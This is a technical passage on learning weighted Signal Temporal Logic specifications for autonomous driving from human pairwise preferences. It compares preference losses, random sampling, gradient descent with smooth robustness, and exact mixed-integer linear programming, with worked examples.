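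**Contradictory answers.** Suppose a person answers "A or C?" twice and changes their mind. Under the count, both answers are wrong if A and C tie. Otherwise exactly one is wrong whatever the weights, so the two answers cancel out. They also nearly cancel under the shifted logistic loss once the gap is well beyond ε. Under Bradley–Terry, their combined loss is log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + log(1 + exp(Δ)), which is smallest at Δ = 0, so a contradiction pulls the two scores together. If the person chooses A seven times and C three times, any positive gap in favour of A minimises the count. Bradley–Terry fits best at a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85, which gives A a 70% chance of being chosen.

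Bradley–Terry is more sensible if the person changes their mind because the rides seem nearly equal to them. If the changes are slips, such as pressing the wrong button, it is better to ignore them. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses whose values at Δ and −Δ sum to a constant. They prove that if answers flip at random less than half the time, the flips do not change which of two scoring functions has the lower expected loss. *RoLNiP* (2023) lists the count and the unshifted sigmoid as having this property, and the logarithmic loss as lacking it. But the theorem concerns an average over unlimited data, not fifty answers. It also assumes that the chance of a flip does not depend on how close the two options are, which is doubtful for people comparing rides.

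Once a pair is in the right order by a comfortable margin, widening that margin doesn't improve the count or the shifted logistic loss any further. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and it rises with the size of an error. One pair that is wrong by 3 adds slightly more to this loss than four pairs that are each wrong by 0.1, so the best fit under Bradley–Terry may order fewer pairs correctly.

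This can happen even when a perfect fit exists. Suppose a person prefers B to A, B to C and A to C. Any k between 1 and 2 reproduces these preferences. If both weights must lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is highest at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where it is 0.27 and A ties with C. The weights 2/3 and 1 get all three answers right but have a likelihood of only 0.22. Multiplying both sets of weights by ten changes the likelihoods to 0.50 and 0.93, so the weights that give the correct order now have the higher likelihood. The overall size of the weights affects the Bradley–Terry likelihood but not the ranking.

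### Scale invariance and the bounded search region

Multiplying all the outermost weights of a formula by the same positive number α does not change the ranking. If the outermost operator is an "and" or an "always", the new score is the min over i of α·wᵢ·rᵢ, which is α times the old score because α is positive. The same holds for the max in "or" and "eventually", and for "until", which takes a min and then a max. A "not" in front reverses the sign of both the old and new scores, so the factor is still α. Every gap Δ therefore becomes αΔ, and no pair changes order.

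Karagulle and colleagues (2023) use this to show that searching only weights greater than 0 and at most 1 misses no achievable ranking. Any valuation can be moved into that region as follows.

1. Take an operator at the deepest level of the formula and divide its weights by the largest of them, m. This divides the operator's score by m.
2. Multiply every weight that applies to that score one level up by m. The score of the whole formula stays the same.
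3. Do this for every operator, level by level, until only the outermost weights can exceed 1.
4. Divide the outermost weights by the largest of them. This divides every trajectory's score by the same number, so the order stays the same.

The nested formula in the first section had weights of 1 and 2 on its "and", and 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on the time steps of its "eventually". Dividing the "and" weights by 2 gives 0.5 and 1, and doubling the step weights gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. The trajectory still scores 6. Dividing the new step weights by 6 gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4, and lowers the score to 1.

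This argument works only if the lower limit is zero. The 2025 paper allows any lower limit of zero or more and cites the 2023 proof, but that proof covers only zero. If both weights in the running example had to lie between 0.5 and 1, k would have to lie between 0.5 and 2, and no allowed weights would produce the rankings A, B, C or C, B, A. A computer search should therefore use a very small lower limit. For gradient descent, the 2023 study replaces the hard limits with a penalty that rises when the norm of the weights grows beyond its starting value.

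With Bradley–Terry, the limits also affect the fit. If some weights reproduce every answer with no ties, increasing the outermost weights always raises the likelihood, so there is no best choice without an upper limit. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models, which give each item its own free score, have the same problem. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains, an item that wins all its comparisons would need an infinite score. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. One person with perfectly consistent preferences never meets this condition, because no chain of wins leads from their least favourite item to their favourite.

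The 2024 study treats the size of the gaps as a measure of how decisive the person is. Karagulle and colleagues scale up the outermost weights until the smallest gap, over all question pairs and candidate valuations, reaches a chosen level, which works only if there are no exact ties. In their experiment with people, every valuation had to assign a probability of at least 0.64 to the more likely answer, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.58.

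### Why the answers fix regions of weights

In the running example, the permitted weights form a unit square, and each of the four rankings occupies a wedge with a quarter of its area. The weights (0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.15) both have k = 1.5, so they rank all trajectories identically and no comparison can distinguish them. Weights with k = 1.2 and k = 1.8 also rank A, B and C identically, but they can rank a new trajectory differently. For example, a trajectory D with margins (1.5, 4) scores 1.5 in units of w₁ at both ratios, which places it above A at k = 1.2 and below A at k = 1.8. Comparing A with D would therefore split the wedge at k = 1.5.

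More answers can shrink the region but never reduce it to a point. Scores change continuously with the weights, so if a finite set of strict inequalities holds at one valuation, it also holds at all valuations close enough to it. These valuations are equally good under the count objective, so the search procedure determines which one is chosen. The 2023 study's random sampler looks for valuations well inside the region by requiring the gap within each pair to exceed 5% of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In the running example, this narrows the range for the ranking B, A, C from 1–2 to 1.05–1.95. Rescaling the outermost weights does not affect this test, because the gaps and the difference between the highest and lowest scores change in proportion.

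When the answers conflict, the best weights can lie in separate regions. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any k above 2 or between 0.5 and 1 matches two of these answers, but any k between 1 and 2 matches only one. Averaging two of the best valuations can therefore give a worse one.

### Collecting the pairs

Bıyık and colleagues warn against questions that are efficient in theory but impossible for people to answer. In their example, a robot is learning a person's preferred speed between 0 and 10 m/s. Asking the person to compare 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference.

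The 2023 study simulated a hundred lawful trajectories per scene and formed fifty pairs whose recordings were separated by a minimum Euclidean distance. Karagulle and colleagues set this minimum by hand, at the point where the differences became hard to see. For the 2024 study, professional racing drivers drove each scene in a simulator with cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious", which produced 17 distinct trajectories per scene.

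Euclidean distance is only a rough guide, since a channel with large values, such as jerk, can dominate it. In the 2024 crossing scene, two similar approaches were 79 apart and both were more than 165 from a third, yet one participant's fitted formula ranked the similar pair second and eleventh. A good question also doesn't require similar trajectories. In the running example, A and C look nothing alike, but a choice between them shows whether k is above or below 1.

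Some questions should appear twice, as in the 2023 stop-sign scene, where participants answered all fifty questions a second time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) defines consistency over time as the share of repeated questions that get the same answer, and defines a separate measure for pairs repeated in the opposite order. The second measure is needed because a person who always picks the first ride will give the same answers whenever the order stays the same. The paper treats a low score on this second measure as a sign of carelessness.

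People's inconsistency also limits how well any formula can be expected to predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If repeated answers are independent, someone who picks their usual option 80% of the time repeats a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so even a perfect predictor would match at most about 80% of new answers. People may be more or less consistent when they compare driving trajectories.

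Inconsistency can also appear without repeated questions, as a cycle in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024) measures it with Kendall's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and falls towards 0 as they become more common. It lists lapses of attention and items that are too alike among the causes. Random answers produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. These checks help an engineer find the cause of a poor fit. If a person's answers are steady and free of cycles but no weights match them, the template is probably the cause, as with the person who ranks B last.

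All the questions should use the same display. In a robot navigation study, *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people saw the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, from above on a screen, and in first-person view on a screen. Their choices agreed between displays only 67–69% of the time. The study didn't repeat questions within a display, so it can't separate the effect of the display from ordinary inconsistency. Where people's choices differed, they tended to prefer shorter and more direct paths on a screen than in virtual reality.

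De Heuvel and colleagues collected 75 answers per person in sessions of about an hour, with forced choices and no replays. Karagulle and colleagues found in 2023 that even fifty pairs could be overwhelming. In 2024 they chose each question based on the earlier answers, which reduced the number to 12 for fitting and 3 for checking the result. With unlimited replays, each scene took less than 20 minutes. So few questions leave little room for repeats. If an engineer repeats five questions, a single changed answer moves the measured consistency by 20 percentage points.

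## Searching for weights by random sampling and by gradient descent

The number of correctly ordered pairs is hard to optimise because it changes only in jumps. In 2023 Karagulle and colleagues tried two approximate methods: drawing weights at random and keeping the best, and following the gradient of a smoothed version of the problem. Neither is guaranteed to find the best weights, but on the evidence so far random sampling, though cruder, is more useful.

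### Random sampling

1. Draw every free weight independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the weighted robustness of every trajectory that appears in a preference pair.
3. Optionally, discard the valuation unless the gap in every pair exceeds 5% of the overall range of scores.
4. Count the pairs that the scores order as the person did, and keep the valuation if it beats the best so far.
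5. Repeat for a fixed number of draws. The 2023 study used 1,000 per fit, and the 2025 Formula 1 experiment used 10,000.

Random sampling needs no derivatives, so it works with the exact min and max and with the count. If acceptable valuations fill a fraction p of the unit box, the chance that at least one of N draws is acceptable is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Share of the box, p | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
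|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | practically certain |
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 63% |

In the running example with trajectories A, B and C, each of the four possible rankings fills a quarter of the box, so ten random draws have a 94% chance of finding any given one. The 5% condition shrinks the target slightly, from 25% to 22% of the box for the ranking B, A, C. The condition is much stricter with fifty pairs, because a single nearly tied pair disqualifies a valuation.

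A separate weight for each time step can make p small. Suppose a clause says "always keep at least 2 m away" over 100 steps. Ride P has a margin of 2 m for the first 90 steps and 4 m for the last ten, while ride Q has 4 m for the first 90 and 2 m for the last ten. A passenger who cares most about the end of the approach prefers P. P scores higher exactly when the smallest of the hundred weights belongs to one of the last ten steps, which happens in a tenth of all draws. With one weight for the first 90 steps and another for the last ten, it would happen in half of them. Three independent conditions, each met by a tenth of draws, bring p down to 0.001, and the chance that a thousand draws all fail is then more than a third.

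p falls as the answers impose more separate conditions or require more extreme ratios between weights. Extra weights do not necessarily lower it. In the 2024 crossing template, for example, 102 of the 307 weights never affect a lawful ride, so they have no effect on p. If the engineer drew the logarithms of the weights uniformly, with weights from 10⁻⁶ to 1, the chance that one given weight is at most a thousandth of another would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 8. The published studies draw the weights themselves rather than their logarithms.

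Nobody knows p in advance, and repeating the search is only a partial check, because every run can give similar results while missing a small region of better weights. For the Formula 1 data, Karagulle and colleagues ran the 10,000-draw search 1,000 times, and agreement with the training data had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet their exact solver, started from the best of 10,000 random draws, found weights that reproduced clearly more of the pairs.

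### Gradient descent

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to decide how to change each weight. The 2023 version runs as follows.

1. Turn the formula into a computation graph, in which each operator is a node that receives the scores of its subformulas.
2. Replace every min and max in the graph by a smooth function with softness coefficient β = 10¹⁰. (A larger β means a harder min.)
3. Add up the shifted logistic loss over the preference pairs, with a shift ε of 0.01 and a steepness M given only as "a large number". Then add the penalty log(1 + θ · exp(‖w‖² − ‖w₀‖²)), where w₀ is the starting valuation and θ is 0.01.
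4. Choose eleven starting valuations, ten at random and one with every weight equal to one, which is plain STL.
5. From each start, run Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The learning rate is 10⁻⁵, and each update uses a random batch of five pairs.
6. Stop when the loss changes by less than 10⁻⁶, and keep the best of the eleven results.

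The graph comes from earlier work on STL without preferences. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone used one to fit a formula's parameters to traffic data in *Backpropagation for Parametric STL* (2019), and gave the construction for arbitrary formulas in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). They take the formula's syntax tree and reverse its edges, so signals enter at the predicates and the score comes out at the outermost operator. Automatic differentiation works backwards through the graph, multiplying the derivatives along each path. To fit preferences, Karagulle and colleagues add the weights as inputs and differentiate with respect to them.

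"Always" and "eventually" need one backward pass through the recording, so their computation time grows in proportion to its length. The time for "until" can grow with the square of the length. The 2023 crossing template has an "until" inside an "always", and the gradient method was too slow to converge on it. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this to the formula's complexity and report no gradient results for that scene. A newer toolbox, *STLCG++* (2025), replaces the step-by-step pass with masks, which let a computer evaluate many time steps in parallel. This should make each update faster but won't reduce the number of updates.

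That number is large because the learning rate is small. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update when the gradient keeps its direction, so a change of 0.1 takes about 10,000 updates. With five pairs per update, one start requires scoring about 100,000 trajectories, plus the backward passes. Random sampling with 1,000 draws and 100 trajectories also requires 100,000 scores. On the stop-sign data, where both methods worked, they reproduced similar shares of the answers, but the gradient method was much slower.

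The penalty on the norm is weak. With θ = 0.01, the squared norm has to increase by about 5 before the penalty adds as much to the loss as one wrong pair. The penalty also falls as the weights shrink, and the published loss does not keep them positive. An implementation has to enforce that separately, for example by optimising the logarithms of the weights.

### Softness, soundness and the critical path

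Leung and colleagues give two smooth replacements for the min of x₁, …, xₙ:

- the softmin, a weighted average: Σ xᵢ exp(−βxᵢ) / Σ exp(−βxᵢ);
- the log-sum-exp: −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−βxᵢ).

Changing the sign of β gives the corresponding versions of max. As β grows, they all approach the exact min or max. As β approaches zero, the softmin becomes the ordinary mean.

A soft min can get the sign of the score wrong. If one conjunct fails by 0.1 and the other holds by 2, the exact min is −0.1. The softmin is about −0.10 at β = 10 but +0.13 at β = 1, which gives a violating trajectory a positive score. The log-sum-exp min never exceeds the exact min, but the log-sum-exp max can exceed the exact max. If "eventually" ranges over 100 steps that all fail by 0.1, the log-sum-exp max at β = 10 is +0.36, because it adds (log 100)/10 to the exact max of −0.1.

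A wrong sign from the soft score matters less during fitting, when the score is used only to find weights. Any positive weights are sound once the engineer puts them back into the exact formula, so the guarantee is lost only if the finished system also uses the soft score. But the soft score can also rank trajectories differently from the exact score, and then gradient descent solves a different problem. In the running example, with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, the exact scores of A and B are 0.4 and 0.8, which puts B ahead. With β near zero, the scores become averages, 1.8 and 1.2, which puts A ahead. For a person who prefers A, these weights would count as a success under the soft score but give the wrong order in the exact formula.

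Setting β = 10¹⁰ avoids this, since the smoothed min over a hundred entries is then off by less than a billionth. But it is then so close to the exact min that the smoothing barely changes the gradient. Any entry more than a few billionths above the smallest gets almost no gradient.

The gradient therefore follows the critical path, the chain of operators from the whole formula down to the one predicate and time step that sets the score. Karagulle and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that the score equals the predicate's value at that step times its base weight, so a small change in any weight off the path does not change the score. In the 2024 crossing template, the critical path of a lawful ride passes through three weights. A batch of five pairs contains ten rides, so at most 30 of the 307 weights receive any gradient from the answers in one update. The rest change only through the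 penalty, which depends on their size and not on the person's answers.

### A start that leads away from the solution

The critical path can also send the descent in the wrong direction. In the running example, where A has margins (4, 1) and B has margins (2, 2), the weights reproduce the single answer "A over B" exactly when k = w₂/w₁ is above 2.

| Starting point | Score of A | Score of B | Gap Δ | How the descent changes the weights |
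|---|---|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | w₂ | 2w₂ | −w₂ | lowers w₂, so k falls |
| k from 1 to 2 | w₂ | 2w₁ | w₂ − 2w₁ | raises w₂ and lowers w₁, so k rises past 2 |
| k from 2 to 4 | w₂ | 2w₁ | w₂ − 2w₁ | already correct |
| k above 4 | 4w₁ | 2w₁ | 2w₁ | already correct |

Below k = 1, the second conjunct determines both scores, and w₁ appears in neither. The only way to make the gap less negative is to shrink w₂, which moves k further from 2. The gap approaches zero as w₂ does, but stays negative as long as w₂ is positive. If w₂ fell below zero, the gap would turn positive, but both lawful rides would have negative scores, so the run would only appear to have succeeded.

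A run that starts at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.9, where k is 1.5 and the gap is −0.3, can reach the solution, since lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by 0.1 each closes the gap. Whether it does depends on M. With M = 10, the first updates change the loss by about 10⁻⁵ each, which is above the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the run continues. With M = 100, the logistic curve is so flat at a gap of −0.3 that its slope is around 10⁻¹², and updates driven by the penalty change the loss by only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ each, so the run stops very close to its starting weights.

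Half of the unit box has k below 1, so gradient descent gets stuck from half of all random starts. Random sampling avoids this problem because each draw has a one-in-four chance of satisfying the answer, regardless of the earlier draws.

More answers sometimes let the run escape the trap. Suppose the person also prefers A to C and the run starts with k between 0.5 and 1. The gap for this second pair, w₂ − w₁, is closer to zero than the first pair's gap, −w₂, so it lies on a steeper part of the logistic curve and has more influence on the update. The second pair pushes k above 1, and "A over B" then pulls k past 2. If the run starts with k below 0.5, the first pair has more influence, and w₂ shrinks as before.

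### Remedies for poor convergence

Karagulle and colleagues looked into three remedies in 2023.

Running gradient descent from several starting points is the most dependable remedy for the trap in the example. The chance that ten random starts all have k below 1 is 1 in 1,024. Starting from plain STL also escapes the trap. The two margins of B tie at that start, where k = 1, so the soft min divides B's gradient between both weights and the net effect is to lower w₁. Multiple starts help less as formulas grow. If ten independent parts of a formula each had a trap that covered half of that part's possible weights, only one random start in 1,024 would avoid them all.

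A smaller M makes the logistic curve less steep, which gives badly ordered pairs a usable slope but makes the loss resemble the count less closely. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the slope never vanishes for a wrongly ordered pair, however large the error. Neither change affects the direction of the gradient, so gradient descent still shrinks w₂ when k is below 1.

A smaller β softens the min and spreads the gradient to weights off the critical path, but it can compromise soundness and, as the averages above showed, alter the ranking that the descent is meant to fit. Leung and colleagues suggest annealing, in which β rises during the run so that early updates use a soft score and the last ones a nearly exact score. *STLCG++* describes this as common practice in deep learning. It seems sensible to try here, though a soft early phase could also move the weights into the wrong region before the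 min hardens. In the running example, averaging favours A over B exactly when k is below 2.

Starting the descent from the best random sample brought no significant improvement in the 2023 experiments. One reason may be the 5% condition, which Karagulle and colleagues wanted partly so that the descent would begin where the logistic curve approximates the count well. Where the approximation is good, the curve is also nearly flat. With M = 1,000 and scores that span a range of 1, a pair that is wrong by 0.05 has a slope of about 10⁻²³, which gives the descent little guidance.

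Leung and colleagues also propose an integral operator, which replaces the min over time with a weighted sum over the interval, so every time step gets a share of the gradient. This operator is unsuitable for a safety rule, because a sum lets a wide margin at one moment make up for a violation at another.

### Newer smooth scores

In 2023 Karagulle and colleagues suggested that a different smooth robustness measure might solve the convergence problem. Several new measures have appeared since, mostly for planning trajectories, where the formula stays fixed and the gradient is used to adjust the trajectory. *GradSTL* (2025), for example, computes derivatives with respect to the signal's variables.

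*SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent proposal. Its smooth min and max give a score that never exceeds the exact robustness, so a positive score proves that the trajectory satisfies the formula. The error at each operator has a fixed limit that does not depend on the recording's length. Entries close to the minimum or maximum share the gradient, while those beyond a threshold receive a gradient of exactly zero.

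They tested it on a simulated robot arm that briefly enters a zone reserved for a person and then waits just outside. The exact robustness was −0.05, a violation. The log-sum-exp score was +0.023, wrongly indicating a pass, and the new score was −0.22. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient that reached the time steps with the violation fell from 0.22 to 0.04 under log-sum-exp and stayed at 1 under the new score.

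That keeps hundreds of harmless time steps from drawing the gradient away from the few that matter. The trap in weight fitting has the opposite cause, because the gradient is so concentrated that w₁ gets none of it. At w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, the weighted margins are 3.2 and 0.4 for A, and 1.6 and 0.8 for B. If the smoothing parameter is 0.8 or less, the new min sends the whole gradient to the smaller margin of each trajectory, just as the exact min does, and the descent shrinks w₂. Soundness also doesn't guarantee the right order. If the smooth score can be up to 0.1 below the exact one, it is certain to preserve the order of two trajectories only when their exact scores differ by more than 0.1.

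Scores built on means are more promising for this purpose. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a generalised mean that passes gradient to every relevant input rather than just one. Damera and colleagues include in their comparison a related measure that has the same sign as the exact robustness. One version of it takes the geometric mean of the margins when they are all positive.

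Multiplicative weights don't work inside a geometric mean, because A and B would both score √(4w₁w₂) whatever the weights. The weights have to be exponents, as in the averaging score that Mehdipour and colleagues defined in 2020. With exponents u and 1 − u, A scores 4ᵘ, B scores 2 and C scores 5¹⁻ᵘ. A beats B whenever u is above one half, and the gap grows steadily with u, so gradient descent finds the solution from any starting point. At u = 0.55 the scores are 2.14, 2.00 and 2.06. This gives the ranking A, C, B, which no weights can produce with the min.

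However, a mean no longer shows the weakest point of a ride. Margins of 0.01 and 100 have the same geometric mean as margins of 1 and 1, although the first ride almost broke a rule. Means also dilute the gradient on violating steps. In the robot-arm test, those steps' share of the gradient fell from 0.024 to 0.0024 under one of the means as the task grew longer.

Both 2026 papers test their scores by optimising trajectories, and neither fits weights to preferences. In their later work on fitting, published in 2025, Karagulle and colleagues kept the exact min and max instead of pursuing smoother scores, and rewrote the search for weights as an integer program.

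## Exact fitting with mixed-integer linear programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. A solver that finishes such a problem has proved that no other solution is better, which neither random sampling nor gradient descent can do. If the best weights reproduce 45 of a person's 50 answers, the engineer knows that no other weights for this template would reproduce more. In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues showed how to write the search for weights as a MILP.

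### Products of unknown weights

In the running example, trajectory A scores the smaller of 4w₁ and w₂. The margins 4 and 1 are data, so both terms are linear in the weights and an MILP can use them directly. Nesting one weighted operator inside another makes the constraints nonlinear, because unknown weights are multiplied together. In "always (a ≤ 10 and j ≤ 30)", for example, the acceleration margin at step 7 is multiplied by both the weight of the acceleration conjunct and the weight of step 7. In the 2024 crossing template, the products contain three or four unknown weights.

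Such constraints are multilinear, meaning they are linear in each weight when the others are fixed, but not in all the weights together. The fit also needs integer variables to select the entry that sets each min or max. Problems with both multilinear constraints and integer variables are hard to solve, so the earlier studies used sampling and gradient descent.

Treating each base weight (the product of all the weights on one path) as a separate unknown makes the constraints linear, but the solution may be impossible to achieve with the original weights. Karagulle and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" over two steps. Suppose the solver returns base weights of 10 for both x and y at the first step, then 10 for x and 12.5 for y at the second. The ratio of y to x changes from 1 to 1.25, which is impossible in the shared version of the rule, so the solver has in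 effect fitted the split version.

### Removing branches with the wrong sign

Logarithms turn products into sums, but they are defined only for positive numbers, and even a lawful trajectory usually has some negative margins. Karagulle and colleagues therefore begin with structural pruning. For each trajectory, they represent the score calculation as a tree, with one node for each subformula at each time step. Starting at the top, they delete every operand whose plain robustness differs in sign from that of the whole formula, then repeat this within the remaining operands.

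Their example uses the formula "at some step from 3 to 5, the signal σ is between 0 and 5" and the signal [5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2]. The table shows steps 3 to 5, with the range written as two conjuncts.

| Step | σ | Margin of σ ≥ 0 | Margin of σ ≤ 5 | "And" | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | removed |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | kept |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | kept |

"Eventually" takes the largest value, 2, so the whole formula is positive and step 3 is deleted. With weights u₁ and u₂ on the conjuncts and w₃, w₄ and w₅ on the steps, the score becomes

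max(w₄ · min(4u₁, u₂), w₅ · min(2u₁, 3u₂)).

The weight w₃ has disappeared. Step 3 would contribute a negative number whatever its weight, and the other two steps contribute positive ones.

The same reasoning covers every operator. A positive "or" or "eventually" has at least one positive operand, so its negative and zero operands can never be the max. A positive "and" or "always" has only positive operands, so none of them need pruning. For a trajectory that violates the formula, the two pairs of operators swap roles. If the signal were [5, 6, 7, −1, 6, 7], the three steps would score −1, −1 and −2. Each step would also have one positive margin (6, 6 and 7), which pruning removes because it can never be the min. The score would then be the max of −w₃u₁, −w₄u₂ and −2w₅u₂.

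The method prunes each trajectory's tree separately, so a weight that disappears from one tree may still matter in another. If a trajectory's robustness is exactly zero, its logarithm is undefined, but the logarithm isn't needed because the trajectory scores zero under any weights.

Weights cannot change the sign of a ride's score, so they cannot reverse the order of a lawful and an unlawful ride or separate two rides that both score zero. The engineer can count these pairs before running the solver and leave them out of the program.

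A linear program cannot contain the infinite values that an earlier section used for rules such as "come to a full stop", so they need separate treatment. A plus infinity inside a min can be deleted because it never determines the score. Karagulle and colleagues avoid infinite values in their Formula 1 template by coding the presence of the safety car as 1 or −1.

### From products to sums

After pruning, all the remaining values for a lawful trajectory are positive. The logarithm always increases, so it can move inside a min or max without changing which entry wins:

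log min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂) = min(log w₁ + log r₁, log w₂ + log r₂).

In the "eventually" example, the logarithm of the score is the larger of

- log w₄ + min(log 4 + log u₁, log u₂), and
- log w₅ + min(log 2 + log u₁, log 3 + log u₂).

The logarithms of the margins are constants that the engineer computes beforehand. The unknowns are the logarithms of the weights, v, which appear only in sums. After solving for v, the engineer recovers the weights with w = exp(v). These are always positive, so this method doesn't need the gradient method's safeguard against negative weights.

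For a violating trajectory, whose score is negative, the program uses the score's absolute value. The smallest of several negative numbers has the largest absolute value, so every min becomes a max and every max becomes a min. In the violating example above, the absolute value of the score is the smallest of w₃u₁, w₄u₂ and 2w₅u₂. Of two violating trajectories, the preferred one should have the smaller absolute value.

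The transformed scores of a lawful and an unlawful trajectory are not comparable. A lawful score of 0.01 has a logarithm of −4.6. For an unlawful score of −0.001, the logarithm of the absolute value is −6.9, which becomes +6.9 when the sign is reversed so that higher is better. A program that compared them would rank the unlawful trajectory first, so mixed pairs have to be decided by the signs of the original scores.

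The method also requires any "not" to stand directly in front of a predicate. If a subformula has a positive score, its negation has a negative one, so they can't both have logarithms. This doesn't limit the rules an engineer can use, because a "not" can always be moved inwards. "Not (φ₁ and φ₂)" becomes "not φ₁, or not φ₂", and "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ". A "not" in front of a predicate reverses its inequality. The weights carry over unchanged, since −min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂) equals max(−w₁r₁, −w₂r₂). In the 2023 crossing template, for example, the condition "if a pedestrian is present and the car is short of the crossing" becomes the alternative "no pedestrian is present, or the car is past that point".

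### Constraints for scores and answers

A solver cannot use "min" directly, so the program describes it with linear constraints. To make y the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ, it uses one selector zᵢ per entry, which is either 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

- y ≤ xᵢ for every i;
- y ≥ xᵢ − M(1 − zᵢ) for every i;
- z₁ + … + zₙ = 1.

The last line makes the solver choose one entry. For that entry, the M term vanishes and the second line requires y ≥ xᵢ. The first line requires y ≤ xᵢ, so y equals xᵢ. For the other entries, M makes the second line too weak to constrain y. A max uses the same constraints with the inequalities reversed and the M term added instead of subtracted.

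Each preference pair has another 0–1 variable, c, and the constraint

log r(s⁺) − log r(s⁻) ≥ ε − M(1 − c).

If c is 1, the preferred trajectory must score higher by at least ε, and if c is 0, the constraint has no effect. The objective maximises the sum of the c's, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs. For pairs of violating trajectories, the left side changes sign. The margin ε is needed because linear programs do not allow strict inequalities. On a logarithmic scale, ε corresponds to a ratio, so with ε = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the preferred trajectory must score about 1% higher.

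Many of the selectors are unnecessary. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, observe that a planner who needs only a lower bound on the robustness can write "and" without 0–1 variables. Similarly, to confirm a preference, the program needs only a lower bound on the preferred ride's score and an upper bound on the other ride's score. The constraints y ≤ xᵢ are therefore enough at every min for a lawful preferred ride, and the constraints y ≥ xᵢ are enough at every max for the other ride. Only the maxes of the preferred ride and the mins of the other ride need selectors.

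### Solving the running example

The running example has margins A = (4, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 5). It has only one layer of weights, so it doesn't strictly need logarithms, but it is small enough to solve by hand. With logarithms to base 2, the margins become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2.32). Only the ratio of the weights matters, so w₁ can be set to 1, which leaves v = log₂ w₂ as the only unknown weight. The scores are

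- A: min(2, v);
- B: min(1, 1 + v);
- C: min(0, 2.32 + v).

The earlier thresholds of 2, 1 and 0.5 for the ratio of the weights are now 1, 0 and −1 for v.

Suppose a person likes A best, then C, then B, and no weights can produce that order. The solver proves this by branch and bound. It first lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives an upper limit on the number of preferences that the weights can satisfy. It then tightens the limit by fixing the variables at 0 or 1, one at a time.

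1. With M = 10 and both of B's selectors at one half, the constraints let B's score appear up to 5 lower than it is. B then seems to rank below both A and C, and all three answers look achievable. The upper limit is 3.
2. The solver fixes B's selector on the first conjunct. B now scores 1 and C can't exceed 0, so "C over B" is impossible. At most two answers can be right.
3. It fixes B's selector on the second conjunct instead. B now scores 1 + v and A can't exceed v, so "A over B" is impossible. Again, at most two can be right.
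4. At v = 1.5, the scores are 1.5, 1 and 0, which gets "A over B" and "A over C" right. Two is therefore the best possible count.

A random search would find weights that match two answers almost at once, but it could never rule out three.

Larger problems take much longer to solve, partly because of M. In steps 2 and 3, the relaxed program still gives the impossible answer a c of about 0.9, because missing the target by 1 uses only a tenth of M. This doesn't matter in the example, since the count is a whole number and a limit of 2.9 rounds down to 2. But if a set of 500 answers contains 20 such conflicts, the relaxed limit is about 498 even though the true maximum is 480, and the solver has to examine many more branches to close the gap.

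The solver may also return weights that barely match the answers. With ε = 0.01, any v of at least 1.01 matches both answers. At 1.01, A's score is less than 1% above B's, so a small error in a recording could reverse the order. A sensible remedy is to solve a second program that keeps the matched answers and maximises the smallest score gap among them, which is also a linear objective. Here it would raise v to at least 2. At v = 2, A scores 4, B scores 2 and C scores 1.

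### What the optimality theorem covers

Karagulle and colleagues state that pruning and taking logarithms leave the optimal weights unchanged. Their proof relies on the fact that the logarithm preserves order, so each min and max selects the same entry as before. This is sufficient when the objective is the number of correctly ordered pairs. If one lawful trajectory scores higher than another, the logarithm of its score is also higher, so every valuation orders the same number of pairs correctly before and after the transformation.

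The margin ε and any lower limit on the weights are additions to the original problem, and either can exclude the best solution if set too high. In the running example, the ranking B, A, C requires B to beat A and A to beat C, while B's score is exactly twice C's. The two ratios multiply to 2, so they can't both exceed √2 (about 1.41). A program that required the preferred trajectory to score at least 1.5 times as much would be infeasible, even though the ranking is possible. Solving again with a smaller ε is a simple way to check for this problem.

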